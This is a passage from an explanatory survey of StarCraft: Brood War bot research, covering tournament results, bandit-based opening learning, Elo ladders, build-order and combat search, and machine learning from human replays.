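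In 2015, UAlbertaBot won more than half its games against every opponent but finished only fourth, with a win rate of 80.2 percent. It played a random race. Against some of the weakest bots, it lost with one of its three races and so won only about two thirds of its games, while the leaders beat them more consistently. UAlbertaBot would have been the favourite in a knockout tournament with long enough matches.

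Results can also be circular, or intransitive. In 2023, PurpleWave won 60 percent of its games against McRave, McRave won 89 percent against Microwave, and Microwave won 71 percent against PurpleWave. Each pair played about 290 games, too many for luck to explain the pattern. The cause was Microwave's fast zergling attacks, which worked very well against PurpleWave but badly against McRave.

Such circles are common. Skynet, UAlbertaBot and Aiur formed one in 2011, although the narrowest of the three results, Aiur's 19 wins in 30 games against Skynet, could be luck. A clearer case comes from the lower places in 2021, where the Protoss bot DaQin won 110 of 150 games against Steamhammer, Steamhammer won 102 of 150 against FreshMeat, and FreshMeat won 104 of 150 against DaQin. *2019 AIIDE Starcraft AI Competition* (Churchill and Kelly, 2019) describes a circle from 2017 that includes all of the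 top ten, in which the seventh-placed bot beat the winner. It reports no real circle of this kind in 2019.

The CIG organisers worried that bots could reach the top by exploiting weak opponents. In 2016 they added a second stage for only the top half of the entrants and erased what all the bots had learned. They dropped it a year later because it didn't seem to change the final results much, and authors hadn't adapted their strategies to it.

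### How bots learn between games

Since 2012, every bot at AIIDE has had a read folder and a write folder. During a game, a bot might record its opponent's name, its own opening and later the result. When every pair has finished a round, the software copies all the bots' files into their read folders at the same time for use in the next round, so no bot gains an advantage by playing its games earlier. Both folders start empty, but authors may supply data prepared beforehand in a separate folder.

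Most learning bots use these records to choose an opening. They face what mathematicians call a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has several slot machines and doesn't know which pays best. Always playing the machine that has done best so far risks missing a better one, but every test of another machine may waste money. UAlbertaBot in 2012 and CherryPi in 2017 used a rule called UCB1. Let *wᵢ* be the number of wins with opening *i* against the current opponent, *nᵢ* the number of games with that opening, and *N* the total number of games against that opponent. The bot tries every opening once and then always picks the one with the highest value of

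wᵢ / nᵢ + √(2 ln N / nᵢ).

The first part is the opening's win rate so far. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for openings the bot has seldom tried. Suppose a Protoss bot has played 30 games against an opponent:

| Opening | Wins / games | Win rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zealot rush | 12 / 20 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 1.18 |
| Dragoon rush | 4 / 8 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.42 |
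| Dark templar rush | 0 / 2 | 0.00 | 1.84 | 1.84 |

The bot picks the dark templar rush, even though it has lost both times. If it loses again, the total for that opening falls to 1.51, which is still the highest, so the bot tries it a fourth time. After a fourth loss the total is 1.32, and the bot switches to dragoons, which a human expert might have known to do from the start.

UAlbertaBot had these same three openings in 2012, and two of them were badly programmed. Its win rate rose from 60 to 68.6 percent during the tournament as it learned to choose the zealot rush, but the games it had used to try the others kept it out of second place, according to Churchill. At CIG that year, he entered it with only the zealot rush and it came second. The learning files didn't work properly there, which may have held back its rivals. Learning was more useful to Aiur, which started AIIDE 2013 winning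 half its games and finished with a win rate of 58.5 percent.

Aiur's files from CIG 2018 show in detail what such a bot learns. Nobody had updated Aiur since 2014, and it had very little skill at controlling individual units. It still won 56 percent of the 2,932 games it recorded, though it also crashed in 318 others. Aiur had six openings and kept separate records for maps with two, three and four starting positions:

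| Opening | Games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Photon cannons built in or near the enemy base | 331 | 49% |
| Early dark templar | 559 | 44% |
| Four zealots dropped from the air | 422 | 71% |
| Early second base | 425 | 46% |
| Strong army for the middle of the game | 361 | 53% |
| Defence against early attacks | 834 | 65% |

Aiur used the zealot drop mostly against opponents it had already found to be vulnerable to it, so this table doesn't show that the drop was its best opening. Against TitanIron, one of those opponents, Aiur played the drop 84 times and won 83 percent of the games. Against Locutus, the tournament winner, it lost all ten games in which it used the drop.

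Learning gained Aiur a few wins against the strongest opponents and many against average ones. Against PurpleWave, it lost every game with five of its openings, but it learned that the cannon attack sometimes worked on maps with four starting positions, where that opening won 18 percent of games. Against ZZZKBot, which specialises in very early attacks, only the defensive opening won any games, with a win rate of 19 percent over 79 games. Against LetaBot, Aiur settled on an early second base and won almost half its games.

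Aiur also gave up on some openings too soon. Against tscmoo, which varied its strategies, it tried several only once or twice on each kind of map. An opening that wins one game in five will lose its first three games 51 percent of the time, so a bot that drops openings after three losses will often drop one that can win. Having more openings to choose from makes this problem worse. *AIIDE 2023* shows that the Zerg bot Microwave tried 60 openings in its last 200 recorded games against BananaBrain at that tournament and won 4 percent of the games.

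UCB1 also assumes that each opening's chance of winning stays the same, which isn't true if the opponent is learning too. At AIIDE 2023, the Terran bot Dragon lost a string of games to Steamhammer until it found that a late attack with many workers succeeded. Steamhammer then switched to openings that could stop the attack, Dragon responded by trying to find openings that beat those, and so on. Dragon used the worker attack in 171 of their games and won 44 percent of them, a much higher rate than with any of its other openings.

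Bots can keep adapting this way for a long time. InfestedArtosis, which finished last in 2023 with a win rate of 8.28 percent, gained 3.1 percentage points between round 100 and round 290, more than any other bot. Stardust's win rate slowly fell during the same tournament while its opponents learned. Running more rounds therefore makes the result more precise but also rewards learning more heavily.

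Bot authors can do some of the learning before the tournament. For AIIDE 2015, Churchill's group spent several days playing test games against older bots and prepared UAlbertaBot for particular opponents, for example with anti-air units against Ximp, which always built carriers. This was risky because the older bots' authors might have changed them, but many hadn't. GIST's 2023 rules ban code that works only against registered opponents identified by name, or only on a fixed list of maps, because others may want to reuse the bot in later competitions or research.

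### Ladders and Elo ratings

A ladder never has to finish a round robin, and authors can send in a new version at any time. By early 2018, authors were updating five or six bots a day on the SSCAIT ladder. Bots therefore play different opponents, and different versions of them, so a plain win rate wouldn't be fair. Ladders use Elo ratings instead, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. If bot A has rating *R_A* and bot B has rating *R_B*, A's expected score is

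E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

Equal ratings give 50 percent, and a lead of 400 points gives 91 percent. After the game, the ladder adjusts A's rating:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A),

where *S_A* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The constant *K* determines how much one game counts.

BASIL is an automated ladder for Brood War bots, and Ecosyste.ms' *basil-ladder / basil* lists its code as public. In October 2026, *Steamhammer* gave BASIL ratings of 2929 for the bot's Zerg version and 2806 for its random-race version. The Elo formula predicts that the Zerg version will win 67 percent of games against the random-race one. If *K* were 20, the Zerg version would gain 6.6 points for each win and lose 13.4 for each loss, so a 67 percent win rate would keep its rating about the same.

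Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every bot's rating on BASIL would change no prediction, so 2929 can't be compared with the ratings of chess players or of people on a StarCraft server. Comparing it with old bot ratings is also risky. For one of its tournaments, AIST wanted bots with an estimated rating of about 1900 on SSCAIT, BASIL or a third ladder, SAIL. This is a convenient entry rule, but each ladder has its own set of bots, so 1900 may not indicate the same strength on all three.

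A single number also can't represent circular results. PurpleWave's 60 percent against McRave in 2023 corresponds to a lead of 70 rating points, and McRave's 89 percent against Microwave to a lead of 363. PurpleWave should then be 433 points ahead of Microwave and win 92 percent of their games, but it won only 29 percent. Any set of ratings for these three bots will badly mispredict at least one of the results. A bot's rating therefore also depends on which opponents it plays. On SSCAIT, viewers and authors could vote for the next match, which helped with testing new versions but can't have made the ratings more accurate.

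Steamhammer briefly reached first place on the SSCAIT ladder on 9 April 2017, although Krasi0 and Iron, in second and third place, usually beat it. It overtook them through a run of wins and by beating weaker bots more consistently than they did.

### Progress and its causes

The clearest evidence that bots have improved comes from old versions re-entered unchanged. UAlbertaBot won AIIDE in 2013, and when the organisers re-entered that version in 2014, it finished seventh of 18. The same version finished tenth of 14 at CIG 2015. Part of this decline was specific to UAlbertaBot, because several bot authors had written strategies to beat the previous champion, but Iron's results also fell. It won 81.5 percent of its games in 2017 and 52.1 percent when the organisers re-entered it in 2019. The 2019 field was half as large and may have had fewer weak bots, so better opponents may not explain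 all of the drop.

Churchill and Kelly also concluded that the best two bots of 2019, Locutus and PurpleWave, were stronger than any before them. They thought SAIDA, the previous winner, would have come third, but it isn't in the official results because Samsung had withdrawn it.

Tournaments show much less about why a bot wins. After AIIDE 2018, MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout* correctly concluded that old-school approaches could still sometimes win. But SAIDA's victory over CherryPi and the other bots wasn't a controlled comparison of methods. SAIDA used some machine learning, CherryPi contained a lot of hand-written code, and the two played different races.

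Even two versions of the same bot can be hard to compare. UAlbertaBot rose from third place in 2012 to first in 2013, almost 10 percentage points ahead of Skynet. Between the two tournaments, its developers made its combat simulator more accurate, removed the dragoon rush, kept the dark templar rush only for games against Skynet, and fixed a bug that sent all its workers after an enemy scout. Churchill considered the simulator the most important improvement, and he may be right, but the tournament tested all the changes at once. To measure the effect of each, someone would have to make one change at a time to the 2012 version and play each resulting bot against the same opponents on the same maps.

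## Search experiments in combat and economy simulators

A tournament tests everything in a bot at once, so researchers who want to test one method can use a simulator instead. Search methods need a simulator anyway, because BWAPI can't return to an earlier position to try another future, and the game runs too slowly. Churchill and Buro, in *Portfolio Greedy Search and Simulation for Large-Scale Combat in StarCraft*, put its top speed under BWAPI at about 800 frames a second. In the 40 milliseconds they allowed for a decision, StarCraft could play one future for 32 frames, little more than a second of game time, but a search may need to try tens of thousands of moves. Researchers therefore wrote small models of the economy and of combat that leave out most of the game.

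### Finding a fast build order

Build orders were the easier problem, because the players seldom interfere with each other in the opening minutes. *Build Order Optimization in StarCraft* (Churchill and Buro, 2011) describes how the planner behind UAlbertaBot's BOSS finds the fastest way to reach a goal such as two dragoons.

A state in this search consists of the time, the player's resources and buildings, whatever is under construction, and the number of workers on minerals and on gas. Each action has a duration and separate lists of what it requires, borrows, uses up and produces. In the paper's example, making a dragoon takes 600 frames. It requires a cybernetics core, borrows a gateway until the dragoon is finished, and uses up 125 minerals, 50 gas and 2 supply.

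The model gives each worker a fixed income of 0.045 minerals or 0.07 gas per frame instead of simulating its trips back and forth. Churchill and Buro took these rates from professional games. Three workers go to every new refinery, and each building takes an extra 96 frames to account for the builder's walk.

If the planner had to consider doing nothing in every frame, its search would be thousands of steps deep. In this model there is no reason to wait once the player can afford the next item, so the planner jumps directly to that moment. For a state *S* and an action *a*, the next state is

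S′ = Do(Sim(S, When(S, a)), a).

*When* calculates how long the player must wait for the resources, *Sim* moves the economy forward by that time, and *Do* starts the action. A plan with 30 actions is therefore only 30 steps deep.

The planner uses depth-first branch and bound. It follows one sequence to the goal, records the finishing time, then backs up and tries alternatives. It drops a sequence as soon as the time used so far, plus a lower bound on the time still needed, is no better than the best plan found. One lower bound is the total duration of things that must be built one after another, such as a cybernetics core and then a dragoon. Another is the time needed to collect the resources for the goal. The planner uses whichever is larger. Neither overestimates the time still needed, so this pruning can't discard the best plan.

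Suppose a player has a gateway, 100 minerals, ten workers mining minerals, and plenty of gas and supply, and wants one dragoon. A cybernetics core costs 200 minerals and takes 900 frames to build, while a worker costs 50 minerals and takes 300 frames.

1. The planner first tries building the core at once. The player lacks 100 minerals and earns 0.45 per frame, which means waiting 222 frames. With the builder's walk, construction starts at frame 318. The core is ready at frame 1,218 and the dragoon at frame 1,818.
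2. The planner then tries making a worker first. The player now lacks 150 minerals. The new worker arrives at frame 300 and helps only with the last few, so the player can afford the core at frame 330, and construction starts at frame 426.
3. The core and the dragoon need at least 900 + 600 = 1,500 more frames, so this plan can't finish before frame 1,926. The planner drops it without looking at what might come next.

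With a goal of twelve dragoons, the extra worker might well repay its cost. Such goals also make the search much larger, so Churchill and Buro limited how many buildings of each type the planner could consider, and added "macro actions" that order the same thing twice in a row, as professionals often do. In *Search Ordering for StarCraft Build Order Optimization*, Stanley and Churchill later worked on the order in which the search tries its options, since finding a good plan early lets the planner prune more of the rest.

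To compare the planner with people, Churchill and Buro extracted 520 build orders from 100 replays of strong Protoss players, 35 of which featured well-known professionals. They gave the planner the same goals in stages of 120 seconds. When the player's build order took less than 250 seconds, the full search matched or beat it about 90 percent of the time, and three quarters of its plans were at least 3 percent faster. For build orders of 250 to 500 seconds, three quarters of its plans took at most 4 percent longer than the player's.

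With macro actions, planning a build order usually took less than a tenth of the time needed to execute it, so a bot could carry out one stage while planning the next.

The comparison was unfair in both directions. The players may have changed their minds partway, which would make their build orders look slow. But the planner knew exactly what to make, didn't have to scout or guard against an attack, and ran its plans in a simplified economy. The result is good evidence that it could schedule a given goal about as well as an expert, but doesn't show that it could choose one. Churchill and Buro also put the planner into their bot, which beat the built-in AI and some amateurs, but they gave no figures. *StarCraft bots* adds that building a given list quickly is usually the right problem in the opening, but that later a player mainly needs to spend money efficiently, which the planner doesn't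 address.

### A simplified battle

In combat, the opponent's choices matter from the start. *Fast Heuristic Search for RTS Game Combat Scenarios* (Churchill, Saffidine and Buro, 2012) presented a small combat model, which Churchill and Buro developed into SparCraft. It models each unit's hit points, armour, speed and range, and its weapon's damage and cooldown (the time between shots). It leaves out acceleration, the fog of war, spells, and units that contain others, such as carriers and bunkers. It also lets units walk through each other, because modelling collisions would require path-finding for every unit, which takes too long. SparCraft skips frames in which no unit can act, and can perform millions of unit actions per second.

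A search that can't follow a battle to its end needs some way to judge an unfinished one. Kovarsky and Buro had proposed a formula called LTD2 in 2005:

LTD2 = Σ √(hit points) × damage per frame, for side A, minus the same sum for side B.

The square root in LTD2 changes the predicted result when one healthy marine fights two marines with half their hit points. A marine has 40 hit points and does 6 damage every 15 frames, or 0.4 per frame. Without the square root, both sides score 16, which predicts a draw. With it, the healthy marine scores √40 × 0.4 = 2.53 and the injured pair scores 2 × √20 × 0.4 = 3.58, so LTD2 correctly favours the pair by 1.05. The healthy marine needs four shots to kill one opponent, but in those four volleys the pair does 48 damage and kills it, leaving one injured marine alive. The square root gives more weight to the number of marines, each of which keeps firing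 until it dies.

Another way to judge a position is a playout, in which both sides follow a simple script until the fight ends. The best script in the 2012 tests targeted enemies with high firepower relative to their remaining hit points, and didn't waste shots on a unit that others were about to kill.

### Searching with dozens of units

Alpha-beta search, the classic method of chess programs, assumes that both players choose their best moves and skips moves it has already shown to be worse than an alternative. In StarCraft, both sides act at once and actions take different lengths of time. Churchill and colleagues had the search choose the two sides' moves one after the other but apply them together, so two marines could still kill each other. The search then jumped to the next moment when any unit could act.

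With 5 milliseconds per decision and up to eight units a side, this search scored 0.87 against the best script when it used playouts, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. It scored 0.64 with LTD2 instead of playouts, and 0.32 with the square root removed from LTD2.

Larger battles have too many joint moves to search exhaustively. If each of 50 units has only two options, there are 2^50, or about 10^15. UCT, a search method that had been successful in Go, focuses on promising moves by applying the UCB1 rule at every position in the tree. Bots use the same rule to choose openings. Churchill and Buro adapted UCT to actions with durations and compared it with a new method, Portfolio Greedy Search.

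Portfolio Greedy Search starts by giving every unit the same script, then goes through the units one at a time, without building a search tree. For each unit, it tries every script in a small portfolio by playing out the whole battle, and keeps the script with the best result. With two scripts and 50 units, one pass takes about 100 playouts, while trying every combination would take about 10^15. The search can miss a plan that works only if several units change their behaviour together.

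Each method had 40 milliseconds per decision. When the armies started apart, as they usually do in a real game, Portfolio Greedy Search achieved these scores over 500 battles per size:

| Units per side | Against alpha-beta | Against UCT |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

When the armies started mixed together, the scores were mostly close to even. Most units could already shoot, so clever movement mattered little. All three methods beat every script in every battle, but the battles ran in the same model that the methods used for planning.

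### The same search in StarCraft

*StarCraft bots* expressed doubts about using SparCraft for micro, rather than just for deciding whether to attack. Churchill, Lin and Synnaeve (2020) tested this use in *An Analysis of Model-Based Heuristic Search Techniques for StarCraft Combat Scenarios*, a paper from a 2017 workshop. They ran Portfolio Greedy Search inside UAlbertaBot, with 10 milliseconds per decision, and played 1,000 battles of each kind against units that just advanced and attacked. They also tested two versions of a script that attacks the closest enemy, one written directly for StarCraft and one whose orders passed through SparCraft.

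| Battle | Script, direct | Script through SparCraft | Greedy search in StarCraft | Greedy search in simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots each | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 5 marines each | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 15 marines against 16 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 15 wraiths against 17 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The simulator predicted a win every time. In StarCraft, the search did well with wraiths, Terran aircraft that can fly over one another, but badly in the large marine battle. The simulated marines had won by passing through each other, which let injured ones retreat while healthy ones took their place, but in the real game they bumped into each other. A script that used only this back-and-forth movement won every simulated battle but scored 0.01 in StarCraft.

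Collisions explain only part of the gap. The closest-enemy script makes no predictions, yet it did much worse when its orders passed through SparCraft, and some of those orders interrupted the dragoons' attacks. Translating between the two programs therefore caused some of the gap, which better engineering might reduce. Even the success with wraiths owed a lot to the kiting script, which scored 0.88 on its own.

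Small changes to settings also had large effects. SparCraft makes a unit wait a few frames between moving and shooting, to approximate the time it takes to turn. Changing this delay from 6 frames to 8 changed the search's score by 0.32 in the battle of five marines a side. Giving the search up to 40 milliseconds hardly helped, because it only found better plans for an inaccurate model of the game. A neural network trained in StarCraft itself did better than the search in all three ground battles, but not in the battle with wraiths.

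### Predicting who will win

A bot deciding whether to attack needs much less accuracy, since it only has to know who will probably win. *Combat Models for RTS Games* (Uriarte and Ontañón, 2016) tested such predictions on fights between human players from 600 replays. On the 4,558 fights that SparCraft could represent, SparCraft with its best script predicted the winner correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for LTD2 and 94 percent for a model based on Lanchester's laws.

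This reverses the 2012 result, in which playouts beat LTD2. The playouts had an advantage then because the battles followed the same simplified rules as the playouts. Human players also don't control their units the way the scripts do. But the percentages probably overstate how well any of these methods would work in a bot. Uriarte and Ontañón used only fights that ended with one army destroyed. These were fewer than one in ten, and many may have been lopsided. Most fights ended when reinforcements arrived.

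Frederick Lanchester published his laws of combat in 1916. Under his square law, if all soldiers are equally good and can all shoot, an army of *A* that destroys an army of *B* has √(A² − B²) survivors. An army of 1,000 that fights two groups of 500 in turn has 866 soldiers left after the first fight and 707 after the second. Stanescu, Barriga and Buro (2015), in *Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft*, found that an exponent of about 1.56 fitted simulated StarCraft battles better than 2. With that exponent, the army of 1,000 would have about 480 left after both fights. When they replaced simulation with the formula in a bot, the bot won more of its games against leading bots from AIIDE 2014.

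Bot authors also moved to simpler tools. Hannes Bredberg wrote FAP (Fast APproximation), which Jabbo16 later translated into Java as *JFAP*. In FAP, every unit attacks the closest enemy or walks towards it. In *a first look at the FastAPproximation combat simulator*, Scott found FAP much easier to understand and correct than SparCraft. FAP also handled bunkers, reavers and carriers, which SparCraft did not. But the early version ignored terrain, while SparCraft kept ground units on walkable ground. Neither modelled collisions or the advantage of high ground, although Bredberg began adding elevation to FAP after reading Scott's post.

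In the comments, the bot author MicroDK reported that FAP was at least twice as fast and made no noticeable difference to the bot's play. Another commenter suggested measuring win rates with each simulator, but Scott replied that this would take a great many games. Christian McCrave, who wrote McRave, stopped simulating fights. According to Scott's *MCRS and TorchCraftAI*, McCrave's library, later renamed Horizon, instead compares the two sides' strength over a short period, including the time units need to get into range and the effect of high ground.

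### Moving squads around the map

Uriarte and Ontañón also applied search at a larger scale, where individual collisions matter less. They divided the map into regions and grouped units by type and region. A group could move to a neighbouring region, attack or wait. In one game, this reduced the number of joint moves from as many as 10^300 to at most about 10^10. They used Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that includes UCT, with a simple combat model to determine the outcomes of fights.

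They tested it in their bot Nova, in 100 games per version against the built-in AI. The best search version won 75 percent and lost none. The rest reached the 20-minute limit, typically with Nova ahead but unable to find the last enemy units. Nova's original hand-written rules won 98 percent and lost 2 percent. The search could also see the whole map, and the game paused while it ran, neither of which a tournament would allow.

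Viazovskyi and Čertický (2018) turned this approach into *StarAlgo*, a library that other bots could use. They added it to UAlbertaBot and played 160 games against the built-in AI, again with the whole map visible. Monte Carlo tree search won 50 percent of its games, and Negamax, a simpler search related to alpha-beta, won 23.7 percent. The difference is unlikely to be luck. But they didn't report results for UAlbertaBot's own rules under the same conditions, so the experiment doesn't show that either search improved the bot.

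### Short tests in the real game

*A Benchmark for StarCraft Intelligent Agents* (Uriarte and Ontañón, 2015) proposed short scenarios that run in StarCraft itself, as a compromise between simulators and full games. The seven types on StarCraft AI's benchmark page include kiting a stronger but slower enemy, fighting an equal army, finding a way around blocked passages, stopping an early zealot attack and replacing a destroyed building. Each type has its own score, and higher scores mean better play. In the zealot scenario, for example, the score is the share of the four zealots killed minus the share of the bot's 25 units lost.

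UAlbertaBot scored −1 there, the worst possible result, because it lost all its units and killed no zealots. Nova scored −0.74. In the easier kiting scenario, where careful movement can win without taking any damage, Nova scored 0.11 and the other three bots scored below zero. Skynet did best in the harder kiting scenario, with 0.17. These tests can reveal a specific weakness that a tournament win rate would hide, and simulator errors can't distort their results. But they have been little used. Twelve of the 28 places in the leaderboard are blank, and the page lists only one research project that used the scenarios.

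## Studies of recorded human games

Replays record what skilled people did in the real game rather than what might happen in a simplified simulation. Researchers have used thousands of them to predict what an opponent will do and to give bots human decisions to copy. Good predictions don't necessarily lead to wins, and only some of these studies tested their models in a bot.

### From a replay to data

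Because a replay contains only commands, it doesn't directly show how much gas a player had or who won a fight. Weber and Mateas (2009), in *A Data Mining Approach to Strategy Prediction*, used only the commands. They collected 5,493 one-against-one games by professionals and top amateurs and converted them into text logs of timed actions, such as "Build Barracks" at 2:04. From each log they kept the time a player first made each type of unit, building or upgrade.

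To recover the game states that a replay file doesn't store, researchers run its commands through StarCraft again while a program connected through BWAPI records the results. Synnaeve and Bessière (2012) did this for 7,649 games in *A Dataset for StarCraft AI & an Example of Armies Clustering*. Their program logged every order and event, each player's resources every 25 frames, and the positions of mobile units every 100 frames.

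A log made by replaying a recorded game includes everything that the fog of war hid from the players, because the engine computes both sides of the game. It also records when each player first saw each enemy unit. Researchers can therefore give a model only what one player had seen and check its guesses against the full log.

*STARDATA* (Lin, Gehring and colleagues, 2017) is a much larger dataset of 65,646 games. It stores the full game state every 3 frames, with about 30 properties for each unit, which is detailed enough to study micro. The original replays take up 5.5 gigabytes, and the extracted states take up 365 gigabytes after compression.

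Many of these games came from a website where anyone could upload replays. Replays from older versions of StarCraft may not play back correctly in version 1.16.1, so Lin and his co-authors removed all games from before that patch series began in November 2008. They also removed games in which the players had stopped spending most of their resources. This excluded replays in which a player was commanding an army that no longer existed and games in which two people were only trying things out, but also some genuine, lopsided games.

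Few students can easily work with a 365-gigabyte dataset. *RedDwarfData* (Merelo-Guervós, Fernández-Ares and colleagues, 2017) offers 4,655 games as plain tables that any programming language can read. The games come from a database that Robertson and Watson (2014) built from Synnaeve and Bessière's replays. Zerg won the largest share of its games in this set, and *RedDwarfData* suggests that it might be the best race for a bot. That doesn't follow, because a race that suits human players may not suit a program.

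| Dataset | Games | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and Mateas | 5,493 | When each player first made each type of unit, building or upgrade |
| Synnaeve and Bessière | 7,649 | Orders, events and sightings; resources every 25 frames, positions every 100 |
| STARDATA | 65,646 | Full state every 3 frames |
| RedDwarfData | 4,655 | Resources and the value of units, whenever a player's resources change |

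### How predictable people are

Weber and Mateas labelled each player's strategy by the advanced buildings the player made first. For instance, a Protoss player who built a stargate was labelled "Fast Air". They used six labels for each race, plus "unknown", and tested how early in a game standard machine-learning methods could predict the right one.

The timing of experts' early actions helps predict what they will do later. Five minutes into the game, the best method predicted the player's strategy correctly 69 percent of the time, and at ten minutes another method reached 91 percent. An older method, which used the order of a player's buildings but not their timing, reached 56 and 58 percent. For the first eight minutes, the learning methods were also more accurate than the labelling rules, which can't be used to identify a strategy until the player has made the building that distinguishes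 it.

A given prediction accuracy is more impressive when play is more varied. In games between two Zerg players, more than 70 percent used the same strategy, so a model that always guessed it would be right more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the best method at five minutes. In games between two Protoss players, the best accuracy was only 49 percent, but no strategy accounted for more than 27 percent of the games.

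Weber and Mateas imitated the fog of war by deleting some of the information at random, and precision fell steadily as they deleted more. Real fog is probably harder, because players deliberately hide the buildings that would reveal their strategy. Weber and Mateas did not use the predictions in a bot, but left that for future work.

### From a scouted building to a plan

Synnaeve and Bessière (2011), in *A Bayesian Model for Plan Recognition in RTS Games applied to StarCraft*, gave a probability to every set of buildings that the opponent might own. They called each set a build tree. If *B* is a build tree and *t* the current time, then

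P(B | t, buildings seen) ∝ P(t | B) × P(B) × C(B).

*P(t | B)* is a bell curve, learned from replays, for the times at which players have the set of buildings *B*. *P(B)* is the probability before scouting, which is set to the same value for all build trees. *C(B)* is 1 if the set includes every building the scout has seen, and 0 otherwise. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives probabilities that add up to 1.

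In a simplified example with invented times, a scout sees a cybernetics core in a Protoss base at 4:30. Only four build trees are possible, and all of them include a pylon and a gateway.

| Other buildings | Usual time | P(t \| B) | C(B) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forge | 3:50 ± 0:40 | 0.00605 | 0 | 0% |
| Core | 3:20 ± 0:40 | 0.00216 | 1 | 9% |
| Core and citadel | 4:30 ± 0:30 | 0.01330 | 1 | 57% |
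| Core and robotics facility | 5:00 ± 0:30 | 0.00807 | 1 | 34% |

The scout hasn't seen a citadel, but the model gives one a high probability because most players who have only a core are at an earlier point in the game. A citadel is a step towards dark templar, so a bot could start building detectors now. UAlbertaBot reacted only once a dark templar had entered its base.

If the scout sees nothing new by 5:30, the probability of the citadel falls to 18 percent and that of the robotics facility rises to 81. This would happen even if the scout had spent the whole minute searching the base and found no robotics facility, because *C(B)* depends only on the buildings the scout has seen. *Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games* (2012) addressed this problem with a model that also accounts for scouting effort, so that a thorough search that finds nothing can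 count as evidence that a building is absent.

Synnaeve and Bessière trained their model on nine tenths of a set of 8,806 replays by experienced players and tested it on the rest. They measured error as the number of buildings in either the predicted set or the real one but not both. The average error of the most probable set was 0.54 with every building visible, and rose only to 1.13 when 80 percent of the observations were deleted at random. With full information, the model could predict about 1.2 buildings ahead before its error exceeded one building, but with 80 percent missing it could hardly predict ahead.

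The researchers built the model for their own bot, BroodwarBotQ, and each prediction took about 10 milliseconds, fast enough for a bot. *Multi-scale Bayesian modeling for RTS games* describes separate evaluations of the bot's models for strategy, tactics and micro, but these don't show how many more games the bot won because of its predictions.

They also used their 2012 dataset to study which mixes of units win battles. When neither army was more than 10 percent stronger, the mix alone predicted the winner 63 percent of the time, the armies' total value 62 percent, and the two together 67 percent. When one army could be up to 50 percent stronger, total value predicted the winner 76 percent of the time and the mix 58 percent. A bot might use such results to choose its units, but the players who chose the better mix may also have been better at fighting.

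### Copying what people build

A bot can also use a model of human decisions to make its own. In *Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning*, Justesen and Risi (2017) trained a neural network to predict what a Protoss player would produce next against a Terran. They used 789,571 decisions from 2,005 games by highly skilled players. The network takes 210 numbers describing the player's units, buildings, research and supply, anything under construction, and the enemy units seen so far. It outputs a probability for each of the 58 things a Protoss player can produce.

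The model's first prediction was right 45 percent of the time, and the right answer was among its top three 77 percent of the time. Always predicting a worker would have been right 26 percent of the time. No model could reach 100 percent, because players in the same position make different choices.

They then put the network in charge of production in UAlbertaBot and played 100 games per version against the built-in Terran AI:

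| How the bot chose what to produce | Games won |
|---|---|
| At random, using the network's probabilities | 68% |
| The same, without information about the enemy | 59% |
| Always the network's most probable choice | 53% |
| Any choice, with equal probability | 0% |
| UAlbertaBot's scripted dragoon rush | 100% |

Random production never won, so the network had learned something useful. But a script that makes no predictions beat the same opponent every time. Against UAlbertaBot's own marine rush, the network won 45 of 100 games, which is consistent with the two being equally strong.

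The bot won 15 percentage points fewer games when it always took the network's most probable choice than when it chose at random in proportion to the network's probabilities, even though always taking the most probable choice gives the highest prediction accuracy. Each version played 100 games, so the margin of error is about 13 points and the difference is probably real. People make rare choices at some point in nearly every game, but the version that took the most probable choice never researched an upgrade, because at any given moment an upgrade was always less likely than another worker or dragoon. It also made fewer than two zealots per game on average, compared with almost 15 for the other version.

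The 9-point difference between the first two rows could easily be luck, though Justesen and Risi took it as further evidence that information about the enemy matters. The prediction test is stronger evidence for this, because removing that information lowered the network's accuracy from 45 to 42 percent on a far larger sample.

They blamed many of the losses on a mismatch between the strategy and the bot. Skilled players like to expand when they are ahead, and the network did the same. But UAlbertaBot controlled its units poorly once it had several bases, so it would have done better to attack early. It also couldn't handle reavers, carriers and some other advanced units, so they had to remove those from the network's choices. In a few late games the network ordered about 20 pylons in a row. Human players rarely get into such a position, so the replays contain few examples of how to get out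 of it.

### Estimating what the fog hides

Most hand-written bots assume that a hidden enemy unit is still where they last saw it. Facebook's researchers trained a neural network to make a better estimate, a task that *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (Synnaeve, Lin et al., 2018) calls "defogging". Dan Gant, who wrote PurpleWave, was a co-author.

One neural network estimated how many units of every type were in each 256-pixel-wide square of the map, either at that moment or up to 30 seconds later. It combined information from neighbouring squares and had a memory, because something a scout saw two minutes earlier may still matter. It was trained on minutes 3 to 11 of each game in STARDATA.

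To score the network, they used F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of predictions that were right) with recall *R* (the share of real cases that the network found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The best network predicted the types of hidden units in each square 15 seconds ahead with a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.49, giving an F1 score of 0.48. The best simple rule scored 0.26. The gap was smaller for predicting the opponent's buildings. A rule that remembered every building seen and added any others the technology tree required scored 0.88, and the network scored 0.94.

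They then gave the predictions to their own rule-based Zerg bot without changing its rules. It played 1,820 games per setting against six well-known bots, including Iron and McRave. With normal vision it won 61 percent. The table shows its win rate when other information went to its army control, its production or both:

| Information | Army control | Production | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real enemy units | 57% | 66% | 72% |
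| Defogger, present | 57% | 62% | 59% |
| Defogger, 5 seconds ahead | 61% | 66% | 61% |
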